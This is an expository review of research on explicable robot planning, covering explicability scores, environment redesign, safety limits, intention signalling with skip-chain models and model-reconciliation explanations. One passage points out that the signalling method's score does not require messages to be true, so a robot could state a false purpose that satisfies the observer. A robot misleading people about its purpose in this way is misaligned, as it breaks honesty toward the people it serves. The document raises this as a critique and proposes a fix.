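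To learn how people weigh these distances, Kulkarni and colleagues asked 20 licensed drivers to watch simulated manoeuvres and mark each action as explicable or not. They then trained a regression model to predict the share of explicable actions from the three distances. The model accounted for 90% of the variation in the drivers' scores. The same drivers answered eight questions about how the car should behave, and the researchers built M_H from the majority answers, leaving out two questions that divided the drivers.

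This score can go up or down as actions are added to a plan. A plan in which a car turns left and parks scores well, but the score drops if the car then switches on its indicator. The planner therefore has to keep looking for better-scoring plans after it finds the first one, up to a limit on plan cost.

On 13 new driving problems, ten people gave the explicable plan a higher score than the optimal one every time. In six of the problems, the explicable plan was just as efficient, so the robot could become more understandable without using a worse plan. Several plans tied for optimal in these cases, and an ordinary planner had no reason to avoid the odd-looking ones.

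The other test used a robot that delivers drinks and electronic devices. Its most efficient plan puts both on one tray, but people expect it to carry them separately in case a drink spills. In eight problems, nine people rated the plans with separate trips higher, though these were less efficient. M_H included a danger that the robot did not account for when ranking its own plans, so following people's expectations also made the robot safer.

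There is still no standard way to measure distance. In their 2024 book, Sreedharan and colleagues let the distance depend on cost or on the actions used, and mostly leave open how to turn it into a score.

### Changing the room

A robot that chooses a less efficient plan to be explicable has to do so every time it repeats the job. In a restaurant or warehouse, changing the surroundings once may take less effort overall. *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* (Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot waiter that has to go around two tables because it can't pass between them. Customers don't know this and expect it to take the direct route. No plan can meet that expectation, but placing two barriers between the tables would lead customers to expect the longer route.

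Their method searches through possible changes and adds up the one-time cost of the changes, the robot's costs over all its future jobs, and the customers' surprise. Surprise fades with repetition. If a customer still notices the oddity with probability γ from one visit to the next, T visits produce

(1 − γ^T) / (1 − γ)

times the surprise of the first. With γ = 0.9, ten visits count as about 6.5. In the restaurant example, the method installed no barriers for a single visit, but chose the two barriers when the robot might serve each customer up to ten times.

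Kulkarni and colleagues also ran the method on three standard planning problems, without human participants. In a block-stacking problem, the simulated observer thought the robot could lift several blocks at once. The chosen changes cut the average inexplicability score by 84.5% and raised the robot's costs by 9.6%. The large drop in the score can reflect a small change in the plan, because the score grows exponentially with the gap in cost between the robot's plan and the expected one. For a single plan, narrowing the gap by about two steps would produce a cut that large.

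In a grid problem, the score fell by 59% and the robot's costs didn't rise. The change removed the observer's belief that the robot could move diagonally. According to the paper, in practice this might mean telling people that diagonal moves are impossible in certain places. Telling them this corrects M_H, so the line between redesigning a room and explaining a robot isn't always clear. A barrier has the advantage of working for customers who never read a notice.

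Redesign doesn't always become more attractive when a task is repeated. In a package-delivery problem, the changes allowed loading and unloading only after the driver had got out of the truck, which added steps to the plan. Over 50 repetitions the method chose to make no changes, because the extra steps would recur every time while the observer's surprise faded.

### When people expect something dangerous

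Zhang and colleagues' formula doesn't limit how much the robot may sacrifice to match an expectation, which matters when the person doesn't know about a danger. *Safe Explicable Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, 2023; final version 2024) gives the example of a robot arm that has to hand someone a box. The person expects the arm to put it at the nearest spot on the table, next to a cup. This is fine if the cup is empty, but if it is full, the arm could knock it over and cause an electric shock. The person may not be able to tell whether the cup is full. A robot with a high α would put the box next to the cup even if it were full.

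A lower α would help in this case, but no single value is safe in general, because a big enough gain in explicability can always outweigh the cost. Hanni and colleagues replace the weighted sum with a limit. Their robot has a policy, which gives an action for every state it might be in, because its actions can have uncertain results. The value V(s) of a policy is the total reward it can expect from state s onwards, with later rewards counting for less. The robot looks for policies with the highest value in M_H, but only among those that satisfy

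V_R(s) ≥ δ × V_R*(s) for every state s

V_R is the policy's value in the robot's own model, V_R* is the best value possible in that model, and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. At δ = 0.9, the robot may give up at most a tenth of its best achievable value, however strongly people expect a different plan.

This usually leaves more than one policy, because one may match expectations better if the robot starts at the door and another if it starts by the table. The method therefore returns a Pareto set. A permitted policy is in the set unless another permitted policy is at least as good in M_H from every state and better from at least one.

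To find the whole Pareto set, the exact search first removes any action that would break the limit even if the robot acted optimally afterwards. It then starts from the robot's optimal policy and changes one action at a time, using only replacements that are no better in M_R. It abandons a line of changes as soon as the policy falls below the limit. A faster, greedy search also starts from the optimal policy. It makes changes that improve the policy in M_H and stay within the limit until it finds no more, then returns a single policy from the Pareto set.

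The difference in speed is large. Hanni and colleagues tested both on a small grid with a cliff along one side. The robot can walk safely along the edge, but the observer thinks it might slip and expects it to stay well away. Even this grid allows 4^16 policies, or about 4.3 billion.

| δ | Policies checked by exact search | Minutes taken | Size of Pareto set | Policies checked by greedy search |
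| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 256 | 0.3 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 2,816 | 1.7 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.90 | about 149,000 | 90.3 | 3 | 19 |
| 0.85 | about 274,000 | 164.2 | 3 | 19 |

The greedy search took about a second or less each time. For bigger problems, the researchers grouped similar states and made the robot act the same way throughout each group. This let them handle a cliff 100 cells long and a cave with 2,116 states, in which a robot can collect two coins while a monster chases it. The robot's optimal policy collected both coins but stayed close to the monster. The observer expected it to keep away and collect only one. With δ = 0.90, the robot collected both while keeping more distance.

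In both worlds, though, the observer is more cautious than necessary. The limit is useful there because it stops the robot from wasting effort on needless caution, but neither world tests whether the limit prevents accidents.

In an experiment closer to the original worry, a real robot had to bring a napkin to someone at a dining table who expected it next to her plate. A vase of water stood in the way, and the robot might have knocked it over by reaching past it. The robot's optimal plan was to leave the napkin by the vase, where she couldn't easily reach it. With δ = 0.85, it drove round to her side and put the napkin by the plate. With δ = 0.80, it moved the vase first and then delivered the napkin. Both of these plans met her expectation without reaching past the vase, but the researchers report no ratings from users.

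Hanni and colleagues assume that unsafe behaviour always has a low value in M_R, and the limit prevents such behaviour only if the rewards make this true. Suppose the best possible value is 100 and δ is 0.85, so the robot can give up 15. A 1% chance of an accident that reduces the value by 1,000 lowers the expected value by only 10, so the rule allows it. The rule also needs positive values. If the best possible value is −10 and δ is 0.9, the robot's plan must have a value of at least −9, which no policy can reach.

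### Learning what people expect

Safe Explicable Planning needs both models in advance and a manageable number of states. A moving car or arm has continuous positions and speeds, and its designer may not know what people expect. Gong and Zhang, in *Explicable Policy Search* (2022), had approached this by learning expectations from feedback. People see pairs of short clips and choose the one that is closer to what they expected. The robot learns a surrogate reward, a number for each action in each state, such that

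P(person chooses clip 1) = e^(U1) / (e^(U1) + e^(U2))

U1 and U2 are the total surrogate rewards in the two clips. The surrogate reward reflects both what people think the robot will do and how they think the world will respond, so the robot doesn't need to learn the two separately. The robot then trains on a weighted sum of its task reward and its explicability, much as in Zhang and colleagues' formula.

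They tested this with a simulated car on a sleety road, where the car in front slowed suddenly. Of 14 people who gave valid training responses, 12 expected the brakes to work well despite the sleet. A car trained only on their feedback braked, stayed in its lane and came dangerously close to the car ahead. A car that ignored their feedback changed lanes at once. A third car, which combined the two approaches, braked first and then changed lanes. Eleven new participants gave the third car an average rating of 7.6 out of 10, against 5.9 for the one that only braked and 5.0 for the one that changed lanes at once. The study was small and the ratings varied a lot, but the difference among the three was statistically significant (p = 0.037).

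The weighted sum gave a safe result here but doesn't guarantee one. In *Safe Explicable Policy Search* (Hanni, Montaño and Zhang, 2025), the robot maximises the surrogate reward while keeping its expected task reward above one fixed limit and its expected safety cost below another. Because safety is measured separately, a good task result can't make up for a dangerous action. The robot learns in small steps, each of which should keep it within both limits. If it breaks a limit anyway, it stops trying to be explicable until it has corrected the violation.

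In one simulation, a robot had to reach a goal on a floor with hazardous areas and boxes. The simulated user didn't know about the hazards but thought the boxes were fragile. A robot trained only for the task pushed a box out of its way. Robots trained on the user's expectations, or on a weighted sum of the task and those expectations, went around the boxes but through the hazards. A robot trained with the new method avoided both the boxes and the hazards.

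In a second simulation, the user expected the robot to press two buttons on its way to the goal as obstacles moved across the floor. With a minimum task reward of 0 and a maximum collision cost of 2.5, the robot pressed only the nearer button. Without the minimum, it pressed both but earned a poor task reward. The researchers averaged the results of each simulation over just three training runs.

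They also had a robot arm pass a cup to a user who wanted it close by, with a glass in the way. When the arm followed only the user's expectation, it knocked over the glass, which the researchers had replaced with an empty plastic bottle. With the new method, the arm nudged the glass aside and put the cup near the user.

All of these tests assumed that the robot had already learned the surrogate reward correctly, so they don't show how well the method works with mistaken or inconsistent feedback. The safety limit applies only on average, so a robot can stay within it and still have a bad accident on a particular run, as Hanni and colleagues acknowledge. When no policy satisfies both limits, they suggest relaxing the one on task performance.

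Even when the robot can safely do what people expect, doing so leaves their false beliefs uncorrected. The woman at the dining table still thinks the arm can reach past the vase, and she may rely on that belief next time. Kulkarni and colleagues defend explicable plans for situations where communication is impossible or the person is too busy to take in an explanation. Otherwise the robot could explain itself, or use a balanced plan, which is somewhat less efficient but needs a shorter explanation. Gong and Zhang concede that their robot will sometimes have to go against people's wishes, and that a real product would need a way to tell them why.

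## A household robot that says what its next step is for

A robot can sometimes explain a puzzling action in one sentence instead of changing its plan. Gong and Zhang developed this idea in 2018 for the household robot in the coffee errand. Their robot plans as efficiently as it can, predicts which of its actions the person won't understand, and says beforehand what those actions are for.

Gong and Zhang considered situations where the plan people expect is too inefficient and a full explanation is too complicated to follow. Other researchers had already built robots that announced their intentions in speech or with projected marks, but these robots spoke at fixed moments or used messages prepared in advance. Gong and Zhang wanted a robot that could decide for itself when to speak and what to say.

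### Why people relabel earlier actions

The robot uses task labels to predict what a person will understand, as the tower-building robot did. Gong and Zhang allow each action at most one label. An action without a label is inexplicable, and one such action makes the plan at least partly inexplicable.

People sometimes change their labels. When the coffee robot drives to the living room, the person can't say what the drive is for. When it comes out with the coffee maker, they label that step "make coffee" and also give the earlier drive that label, because they now know what it led to.

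The action that explains a robot's move may come several steps later. In another of Gong and Zhang's examples, a robot has to clean a locked bathroom. The key is in one bedroom and the vacuum cleaner is in the other, but the person believes the bathroom is open and the vacuum cleaner is already inside. The robot drives to the first bedroom, picks up the key, drives to the bathroom and unlocks the door. Unlocking the door explains the first drive, but in the tower robot's linear-chain model, its influence has to pass through the labels of the two actions in between and can weaken on the way.

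Gong and Zhang therefore record a relabelled plan twice in their training data. The first copy has the labels the observer gave at the time. The second has the revised label for an action and a direct link between that action and the later one that explained it. The model can then learn both the observer's initial labels and the revision. It also accounts for the distance between the two actions, because people remember only a limited stretch of what they have seen.

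### Linking distant actions

A model with such links is called a skip-chain conditional random field. *Collective Segmentation and Labeling of Distant Entities in Information Extraction* (Sutton and McCallum, 2004) introduced it to extract details such as speakers' names from emails announcing seminars. One email listed Robert Booth as the speaker and elsewhere described him as a manager of control engineering. Only the listing made it clear that he was the speaker, and a linear-chain model made a mistake. The skip-chain model links the two occurrences of "Booth", so the listing helps it identify him as the speaker in the description too.

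They tested it on 485 emails. The linear-chain model mislabelled an average of 30.2 words from speakers' names that it had labelled correctly elsewhere in the same email. Adding the links reduced this to 4.8. The model with links was slightly worse at finding times and places, where repeated words caused fewer of the errors.

In the robot's case, the links run from an inexplicable action to later actions that might explain it. The probability that a person gives the plan π a particular sequence of labels L is

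P(L | π) = (1/Z) × Π Ψ(l_t, l_(t−1), π) × Π Ψ(l_u, l_v, π)

The first product is over the links in the chain and has the same role as the "fit" and "link" parts of the tower robot's model. The second product is over the skip links, where u is the inexplicable action and v is a later one. Z has the same role as before.

Suppose that without a skip link, the coffee robot's drive has a weight of 1 for "make coffee" and 4 for "no label" (invented figures), so the person has a 20% chance of labelling the drive "make coffee". A skip link connects the drive to the later action of fetching the coffee maker. If that action is labelled "make coffee", the link multiplies the first weight by 12, which raises the chance to 12 out of 16, or 75%. If the two actions were further apart, the model might have learned a multiplier of only 4, which would give 50%.

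Skip links can make the calculations much harder. In a linear chain, a computer can add up the weights of all possible label sequences exactly by working along the chain. *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields* (2010) explains that when the links form loops, the same method may give only an approximate answer or fail to settle on one. *Regular-pattern-sensitive CRFs for Distant Label Interactions* (2024) identifies this weakness in skip-chain models and proposes instead that a designer specify patterns of labels, which can stretch over any distance.

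The robot can avoid the problem when it is choosing a message. Each skip link then connects the inexplicable action to a label the robot is considering revealing, which the robot treats as known. The link therefore only changes how likely each label for the inexplicable action is. The labels that are still uncertain form an ordinary chain, or several short ones.

### Choosing the moment and the message

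Gong and Zhang illustrate the search with a plan of six actions, a0 to a5. The robot predicts that the person will label all of them except a2. It then looks for a signal that would fill the gap and chooses one that comes just before a2 and reveals what a3 and a4 are for.

| Action | Predicted label without a signal | Role in the search for this signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a0 | T0 | already seen, label fixed |
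| a1 | T1 | already seen, label fixed |
| a2 | none | needs a label |
| a3 | T3 | label revealed |
| a4 | T4 | label revealed |
| a5 | T5 | needs a label |

The robot carries out the whole search before it starts moving:

1. It picks a possible moment for the signal, t_s. For example, t_s = 2 is the moment between a1 and a2.
2. It fixes the predicted labels of all actions before that moment, because the person will already have seen them.
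3. It picks one or more of the other actions, leaving out the inexplicable one, and a task label to reveal for each.
4. It calculates the probability that every remaining action will get a label.
5. It repeats this for the other moments and messages, and keeps the combination with the highest probability.

The score for a signal is

s = Σ P(L̂ | labels before t_s, revealed labels, π)

Here L̂ stands for the labels of the remaining actions, which the robot has neither fixed nor revealed. The sum covers every way of giving all of them a real task label. By the definition of conditional probability, this is the same as

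s = (weight of all labellings with no gaps) / (weight of all labellings, with or without gaps)

with the fixed and revealed labels in place on both sides of the division. Z appears on both sides and cancels, so the robot doesn't need to calculate it.

In the six-action plan, only a2 and a5 remain. Suppose that once the robot has revealed T3 and T4, the real task labels for a2 have a combined weight of 7, against 3 for no label. For a5, the weights are 9 and 1. The two labels don't influence each other because the robot treats everything that connects them as known. The total weight is therefore 10 × 10 = 100. Of this, 7 × 9 = 63 gives both actions a real task label, so the score is 0.63. A message with a different label for a4 might raise a2's chance of getting a real task label to 0.8 but lower a5's to 0.7. Its score would be 0.56, so the robot would prefer the first message.

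The robot puts the winning labels into a template, "I will [ACTION] in order to achieve [TASK]", and joins any further tasks with "and then". In the example, it would say that it will do a2 in order to achieve T3 and then T4. If it can't find a message that explains the action, it says only "I will [ACTION]." A third template also mentions tasks that come before the inexplicable action, but Gong and Zhang's final program never used it.

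When a plan has several inexplicable actions, the robot can search for all the signals together, or search for the first signal and then for each of the others as it carries out the plan.

### How many messages there are to compare

With two task labels and three future actions, the robot can reveal the first label, the second label, or nothing for each action. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. One of them reveals nothing for any action, which leaves 26 possible messages at each moment. With m labels and k actions, the number of possible messages is (m + 1)^k − 1.

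The full algorithm allows more. If the robot speaks early, it can also reveal labels for actions between the signal and the inexplicable action. For the six-action plan with two task labels, the numbers are:

| Moment of the signal | Actions whose labels the robot can reveal | Possible messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before a0 | a0, a1, a3, a4, a5 | 242 |
| Before a1 | a1, a3, a4, a5 | 80 |
| Before a2 | a3, a4, a5 | 26 |

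A computer can easily check 348 messages. But if a plan has 20 actions and the first is inexplicable, there are more than 1.1 billion possible messages for the first moment alone. Gong and Zhang therefore let the robot reveal only the labels of the three actions after the inexplicable one. They also limit how early it can speak, because they assume a very early signal may not help. With these restrictions, the program finds the best signal in a few seconds.

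Gong and Zhang write the limit on timing as i − 3 ≤ t_s < i, where i is the number of the inexplicable action. This excludes t_s = i, the moment just before the action, which is when the robot speaks in their six-action example. It would also prevent the coffee robot from announcing its first drive, because there is no earlier moment. The limit is probably a mistake. In their workshop paper from earlier that year, they numbered the moments differently, so that the one just before a2 was t_s = 1. With that numbering, the same limit allows the moment just before the action and the two before that.

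Signaling early has a disadvantage in the score. If the robot speaks before a1 instead of before a2, a1's label is no longer fixed and becomes one more label that might be missing. Speaking early is worthwhile only if the person would otherwise give a1 a label that makes a2 harder to understand. Suppose the bathroom key is in the kitchen. The person sees the robot drive there, labels the drive "make coffee", and then can't understand why it picks up a key. If the robot first says it is going to clean the bathroom, the person can make sense of both actions.

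### What the score ignores

Gong and Zhang wanted to avoid burdening people with messages about every step, but their score doesn't account for a message's length. Longer messages tend to score higher, because once the robot reveals an action's label, that action no longer counts among those that might go unlabelled. In the example with a score of 0.63, if the robot also reveals a label for a5, only a2 might still go unlabelled, and the score rises to 0.70 unless the extra skip link makes a2 harder to label. The limit of three revealed labels keeps messages fairly short, but a small penalty for each task mentioned would address the problem more directly.

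The score also doesn't require the message to be true. The robot tries every task label for each action it might mention, whether or not the action serves that task, and calculates how well the rest of the plan would make sense if the label were right. How well the label suits the action itself makes no difference, because that weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. If people more readily accepted a trip to the living room as part of cleaning the bathroom than as part of making coffee, a coffee robot could say that it was going there to clean the bathroom. The person would be satisfied but mistaken about the robot's purpose, like the one who thought it was going to its charger.

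This would be easy to fix, since the robot knows what each of its actions is for. If it considered only true labels, it would only have to choose which of the three to reveal, leaving seven possible messages instead of 26. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* enforces honesty about the plan by giving a score of minus infinity to any message that mentions an action outside it.

The method also assumes that hearing about an action affects people the same way as seeing it. The skip links learn how people relabel an action after watching what follows, and the robot uses them to predict what people will think after being told what follows. But someone who sees the robot carrying the coffee maker has much less reason for doubt than someone who only hears that it is going to make coffee. A listener who suspects that the robot is faulty may not believe the message, and the score has no term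 for that.

### The simulated house

Gong and Zhang tested the method in a simulated house with a living room, a kitchen, a bathroom and two bedrooms. The robot has to make a cup of coffee and clean the bathroom. To make coffee, it needs a coffee maker and beans, and it has to work in the kitchen, where the water is. It needs a vacuum cleaner to clean the bathroom. The coffee maker, beans, vacuum cleaner and door keys can be in various rooms, and the bathroom and bedroom doors may be locked. The robot keeps track of all this, but the person watching doesn't.

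The researchers used two task labels, "make coffee" and "clean bathroom". They generated the training data from rules for what an observer would think, rather than collecting it from people. The rules assume, for example, that the observer always expects the robot to clean the bathroom by getting the vacuum cleaner and going there. Actions that fit these expectations got the corresponding label, and the rest got none. A second pass labelled each remaining action with the task it actually served, which was always possible because the robot's plans contained no useless actions.

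The model therefore learned the researchers' theory of how people interpret a robot, including the assumption that everyone eventually works out the robot's purpose. A real observer might forget the first trip to the bedroom, or decide that the robot had gone there by mistake. If the rules are wrong about what puzzles people, the robot will explain actions people already understand and leave confusing ones unexplained.

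Having only two task labels also limits what the robot can say. Before driving to the living room, it couldn't say that it was going to fetch the coffee maker, as the robot in the coffee errand did. Its message would be closer to "I will go to the living room in order to make coffee." Gong and Zhang's claim that signalling doesn't require people to update their knowledge is more plausible for a message like this, though the person can still guess that something needed for coffee is in the living room. But the message is also less useful to someone who has ordered only coffee, since they already knew what the robot was supposed to do. In the simulated house, the robot had two jobs, so people could at least learn from the message which one it was working on.

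### Fewer questionable actions

The main study had 20 participants in each of two conditions, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant assessed 16 scenarios. They knew the robot's goal, saw its actions one at a time, and marked each action "questionable" or "continue". Both groups saw the same scenarios, but one group also read messages the robot had generated.

Gong and Zhang added some random actions to the plans and tested how well participants could tell them from the real ones. The participants knew that random actions had been added.

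| | Average per plan | Above the number of random actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random actions inserted | 1.75 | – |
| Questionable actions, no signals | 3.03 | 1.28 |
| Questionable actions, with signals | 2.48 | 0.73 |

The signals reduced the total number of flagged actions by 18%. If participants caught every random action, the number of valid actions they wrongly flagged fell by about 43%, from 1.28 to 0.73 per plan.

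But participants may not have caught every random action, and Gong and Zhang don't report how many flags went to random actions and how many to valid ones. Signals could have made people more trusting in general, so that they also let more random actions pass. If the group without signals caught all 1.75 random actions per plan and the group with signals caught only 1.5, the group with signals would have flagged 0.98 valid actions per plan, and the reduction in flagged valid actions would be 23% instead of 43%.

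The researchers also don't say whether the robot ever gave a message with a random action. If it never did, any message meant that the action was real, and participants could have learned to press "continue" whenever they saw one, whatever it said. The faulty robot in the coffee errand raised the same issue. A control group that saw only announcements such as "I will go to the living room" would have shown whether the stated purpose made any difference.

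The researchers report no significance test or measure of how much participants varied. With 20 people in each group, a difference of 0.55 flags per plan would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level if the standard deviation of participants' own averages was below about 0.86. That is possible, but the published results are not enough to confirm it or rule it out.

An earlier pilot, described in Gong and Zhang's workshop paper, gives some support. It used a similar three-bedroom house and a robot that made coffee or cleaned a room. Participants flagged an average of 1.60 actions per plan without signals and 0.99 with them, a drop of 38%. The paper doesn't mention any random actions, so this drop is probably best compared with the 43% in the main study. The two results are close, but they come from the same researchers and nearly the same set-up, and the paper doesn't report the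 number of participants or a significance test.

Both studies compared the method only with silence. The later paper doesn't include the comparisons with projected marks, belief correction and explicable planning that were promised in the workshop paper. It also has no condition in which the robot announces every step. That comparison matters most for the method's main claimed advantage, choosing messages carefully, because a robot that talked constantly might have reduced the flags even further. Adding that condition and measuring the participants' workload would have shown whether choosing messages carefully reduced it.

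The flags also measure criticism rather than understanding. A participant may press "continue" because they know what the robot is doing or because the message sounds sensible. Three comments in the paper suggest that some participants understood more. One person wrote that they "could try to help more" once they had some insight into the robot's intentions. But nobody had to say what an action was for or predict the next one. Later researchers asked more direct questions. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, for example, measured people's surprise and their wish for an explanation.

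### Testing whether people understand

*Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, which cites the workshop paper, tests understanding by asking people to guess the robot's goal. In its study, a simulated warehouse robot had to pick up two objects and leave by one of three doors, but participants didn't know which objects or which door. The robot described its plan one action at a time, and after each statement participants chose one of three possible goals or said they didn't know.

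The robot picks the statements that best separate its own plan from the others that the listener might have in mind. The information gained from a statement o is

log P_H(o | π_R) − log E[P_H(o | π)]

The first term is the probability of the statement given the robot's real plan, π_R, and the second is its average probability over all the plans the listener considers. Suppose the listener considers four plans of the same length equally likely. If all four go through the central corridor, the listener learns nothing when the robot mentions the corridor. If only one includes picking up a red circle, mentioning the circle gives the listener two bits of information, enough to identify one plan out of four.

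Ten people each worked through 12 scenarios. They guessed the robot's goal correctly 85% of the time after hearing about 20% of its plan, usually two actions. To do as well, they needed about half of the plan when the robot described it backwards and almost all of it when the robot described it in order. Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.04 and p = 0.0014, respectively), though the sample was small.

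The result supports Gong and Zhang's decision to explain an action by what comes after it. A plan's first steps are often common to many plans, while its later steps reveal the goal. But the person waiting for coffee already knows the goal, unlike the warehouse visitors, and so needs different information.

The information measure can take this into account, because it also covers what the listener believes about the starting situation. Suppose the person considers only two plans, one with the coffee maker in the kitchen and one with it in the living room. "I will go to the living room" and "I will fetch the coffee maker from the locker" would be equally informative, because each action appears only in the living-room plan. A perfectly rational listener could work out the rest from either sentence, but a person who hadn't thought of the locker would understand only the one that mentions it.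 Gong and Zhang's template at least adds a purpose to the action, which "I will go to the living room" lacks.

### What became of the method

Gong and Zhang presented their paper at a robotics conference in Nanjing in August 2018, and Scopus lists 25 citations of it. Chakraborti and colleagues, in their taxonomy of the field, describe predictable and legible behaviour as special cases of implicit signalling, for situations where communication is unwanted. The lab moved on to other approaches. Zhang's *EAGER*, a summary of a project on differences between people's and robots' models, lists work on explicable planning and on splitting up and ordering explanations, but no extension of the skip-chain search.

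In one of these projects, Hanni and Zhang (2021) returned to the observation that people change their minds as they watch. Their paper, *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming*, describes an imagined robot that has to retrieve four valuables, A to D, from a burning building. Its supervisor expects it to take the shortest route and collect D first. But the robot is sensitive to heat and avoids a long corridor near the fire, so it starts with C. The supervisor may then conclude that it is avoiding the fire.

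The robot's optimal plan would next take it to D and then through a short passage near the fire to A. This would confuse the supervisor, who has just concluded that the robot avoids fire. Hanni and Zhang's robot instead takes a slightly longer route and collects B before A. It has used its first move to change what the supervisor expects, and this route fits the new expectation.

To plan this way, the robot tracks the probability b^t(M) that the person holds each possible model M at step t. It scores a plan by the average, over all its steps, of

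Σ P(next action fits a plan the person now expects | M) × b^t(M)

and subtracts a weighted cost. In a block-stacking test, there were four features of the robot that the simulated person might misunderstand, which made 16 possible models. The person began by considering all of them equally likely and carried their beliefs over from one problem to the next. Over ten problems, their belief in the true model rose steadily but slowly, because most actions fitted at least one plan in every model. Mistakes in observing the actions slowed it further.

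Relabelling gives an earlier action a new meaning, while this method changes what the person expects next. A signalling robot could benefit from both. Gong and Zhang's robot predicts people's labels with a model that stays the same from one plan to the next, so it might announce the trip to the living room every morning, long after the person had learned where the coffee maker was. It could stop making the announcement if it also tracked what the person had learned.

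It is still unclear how much the timing of a signal matters. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) finds that earlier frameworks focused on what to communicate and left large gaps on how and when. Gong and Zhang's algorithm chooses when to signal, but they did not compare the same message at different moments. The same lab also addressed timing in *Online Explanation Generation for Human-Robot Teaming* (2019), for explanations of how the two models differ. That method splits an explanation into pieces and delivers them during the plan to reduce the listener's mental load.

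## A search-and-rescue robot with a newer map: correcting the supervisor's beliefs

A robot that explains how its model differs from the observer's has to decide which differences to mention. After an earthquake, a building may differ from its old map in dozens of places, but only a few affect any one route. In 2017, Chakraborti and colleagues published a method for choosing which differences to explain, which they called model reconciliation. It finds the shortest list of corrections that makes the robot's plan the best one in the observer's model too.

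The usual example is a rescue robot. The robot is inside a damaged building and knows what it looks like now, while its supervisor is outside with a map from before the disaster. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, have the robot take a picture in another part of the building. The supervisor expects it to go down a corridor, but rubble has blocked the way. The robot's best route leads through gaps where walls have collapsed. It could also use a passage full of movable rubble, which it would have to clear first. With invented costs, the routes look like this:

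| Route | Cost in M_R (current map) | Cost in M_H (old map) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Down the corridor | impossible | 6 |
| Through two gaps in the walls | 9 | impossible |
| Through the passage, clearing rubble | 14 | 14 |

### The shortest sufficient explanation

A correction changes one item in M_H to match M_R. The item can be a starting fact, part of the goal, or a precondition, effect or cost of an action. An explanation E is a set of corrections, and it is complete if

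C(π*, M_H + E) = C*(M_H + E)

Here π* is the robot's optimal plan, C(π*, M_H + E) is its cost in the corrected model, and C*(M_H + E) is the lowest cost of any plan in that model. A minimally complete explanation is a complete explanation with the fewest possible corrections.

| What the robot tells the supervisor | Cheapest route in the corrected M_H | Robot's route in the corrected M_H |
| --- | --- | --- |
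| Nothing | corridor, 6 | impossible |
| The corridor is blocked | clearing rubble, 14 | impossible |
| Both gaps are open | corridor, 6 | possible, 9 |
| The corridor is blocked and both gaps are open | through the gaps, 9 | optimal, 9 |

The minimally complete explanation has three corrections. If a staircase in another wing has also collapsed, the robot doesn't mention it, because it doesn't affect this plan.

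The third row shows why the plan has to be optimal in the corrected model, not just possible. A supervisor who has heard only about the gaps can see that the robot's route works but will still wonder why it doesn't use the corridor. Chakraborti and colleagues cite psychological research finding that people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another.

An intention signal, such as "I will go through the east wall in order to take the picture", would give only the purpose of the step. The supervisor would have to guess that the wall has a gap and that something is wrong with the corridor. A correction states both facts and lets the supervisor work out why they make the route a good one. It also stays useful after the robot has taken its picture, because a supervisor who knows about the corridor won't send a paramedic down it. But to find the right correction, the robot needs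 an explicit copy of M_H, which a signalling robot doesn't need.

The robot could choose corrections in simpler ways. It could list every difference between the models, which is always complete but may be far too long, or only the differences that concern actions in its own plan. In the example, the second list would include the gaps but leave out the corridor, which the robot never enters.

A minimally complete explanation can stop working when the observer learns more. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm. Fetch has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Tucking in the arm also lowers the torso, so one action does both. To a user who knows none of this, the tucking looks like a waste of time, and the correction "driving requires a tucked arm" is enough to explain it. But if the user later learns that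 driving also requires a lowered torso, and still doesn't know that tucking lowers it, the plan will seem to be missing a step.

A minimally monotonic explanation avoids this problem. It is the shortest explanation that stays complete whatever else the observer learns about M_R. For Fetch, it replaces the original correction with two others: tucking the arm lowers the torso, and driving requires a lowered torso.

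### Searching through possible models

An ordinary planner searches through sequences of actions. To find a minimally complete explanation, the robot searches through versions of the observer's model:

1. It starts with M_H and no corrections.
2. It finds the cheapest plan in the current model and compares its cost with that of the robot's plan.
3. If the costs are equal, it stops and returns the corrections made so far.
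4. Otherwise, it makes a new model for each remaining difference by correcting that difference alone, and adds these models to a queue.
5. It takes the model with the fewest corrections from the queue and goes back to step 2.

The first model that passes the test gives a shortest explanation, because the search has already tried every model with fewer corrections. In the damaged building there are four differences, counting the staircase, so there are 2^4 = 16 possible models. Eleven of them have fewer than three corrections, so the robot checks between 12 and 15 models to find the answer, solving a planning problem for each one.

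Chakraborti and colleagues speed this up by prioritizing corrections that affect an action in the robot's plan or in the plan the observer would currently expect. On one block-stacking problem, this cut the time from 168 seconds to 73. The search for a minimally monotonic explanation instead starts from M_R and looks for the largest set of differences that the robot can safely leave uncorrected.

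The researchers tested the method by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from the simulated human's model. With ten differences between the models, the minimally complete explanations contained two or three corrections in block-stacking problems and one or two in rover problems. In package-delivery problems with five differences, they contained four or five, so the robot had to explain nearly every difference. How much the robot can leave out depends on how many of the differences matter to the plan.

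Several explanations can tie for the shortest. The basic method treats them as equally good, but *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* reports that users value them differently. A designer who knew these preferences could give each correction its own weight and keep the same search.

### Testing the explanations on people

In 2018, Chakraborti and colleagues studied whether people explain plans this way and whether they understand such explanations. In the first of two studies, students played the robot. They saw the current map with a route on it, next to a teammate's map that might be out of date. They marked the changes they thought would convince the teammate that the route worked and was the best one.

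Twelve people explained 12 plans each under these instructions, and they mostly listed every difference between the maps. Ten others also had to use as little information as possible, and they mostly gave minimally complete explanations. (The researchers excluded another five people who had misunderstood the task.)

This is fairly weak evidence for Sreedharan and colleagues' view that people often work out such explanations naturally. The second group was told to make the plan optimal on the teammate's map with the least information, which is almost the definition of a minimally complete explanation. The study does show that people can find these explanations when asked. The first group may have listed everything because the maps had few differences and there was no time limit.

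Participants were more confident that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many added written notes, and some compared the cost of the route with the cost of alternatives. Others left out facts that the teammate could infer from seeing the plan succeed. For example, a teammate who sees the robot drive through a corridor can infer that the corridor was clear.

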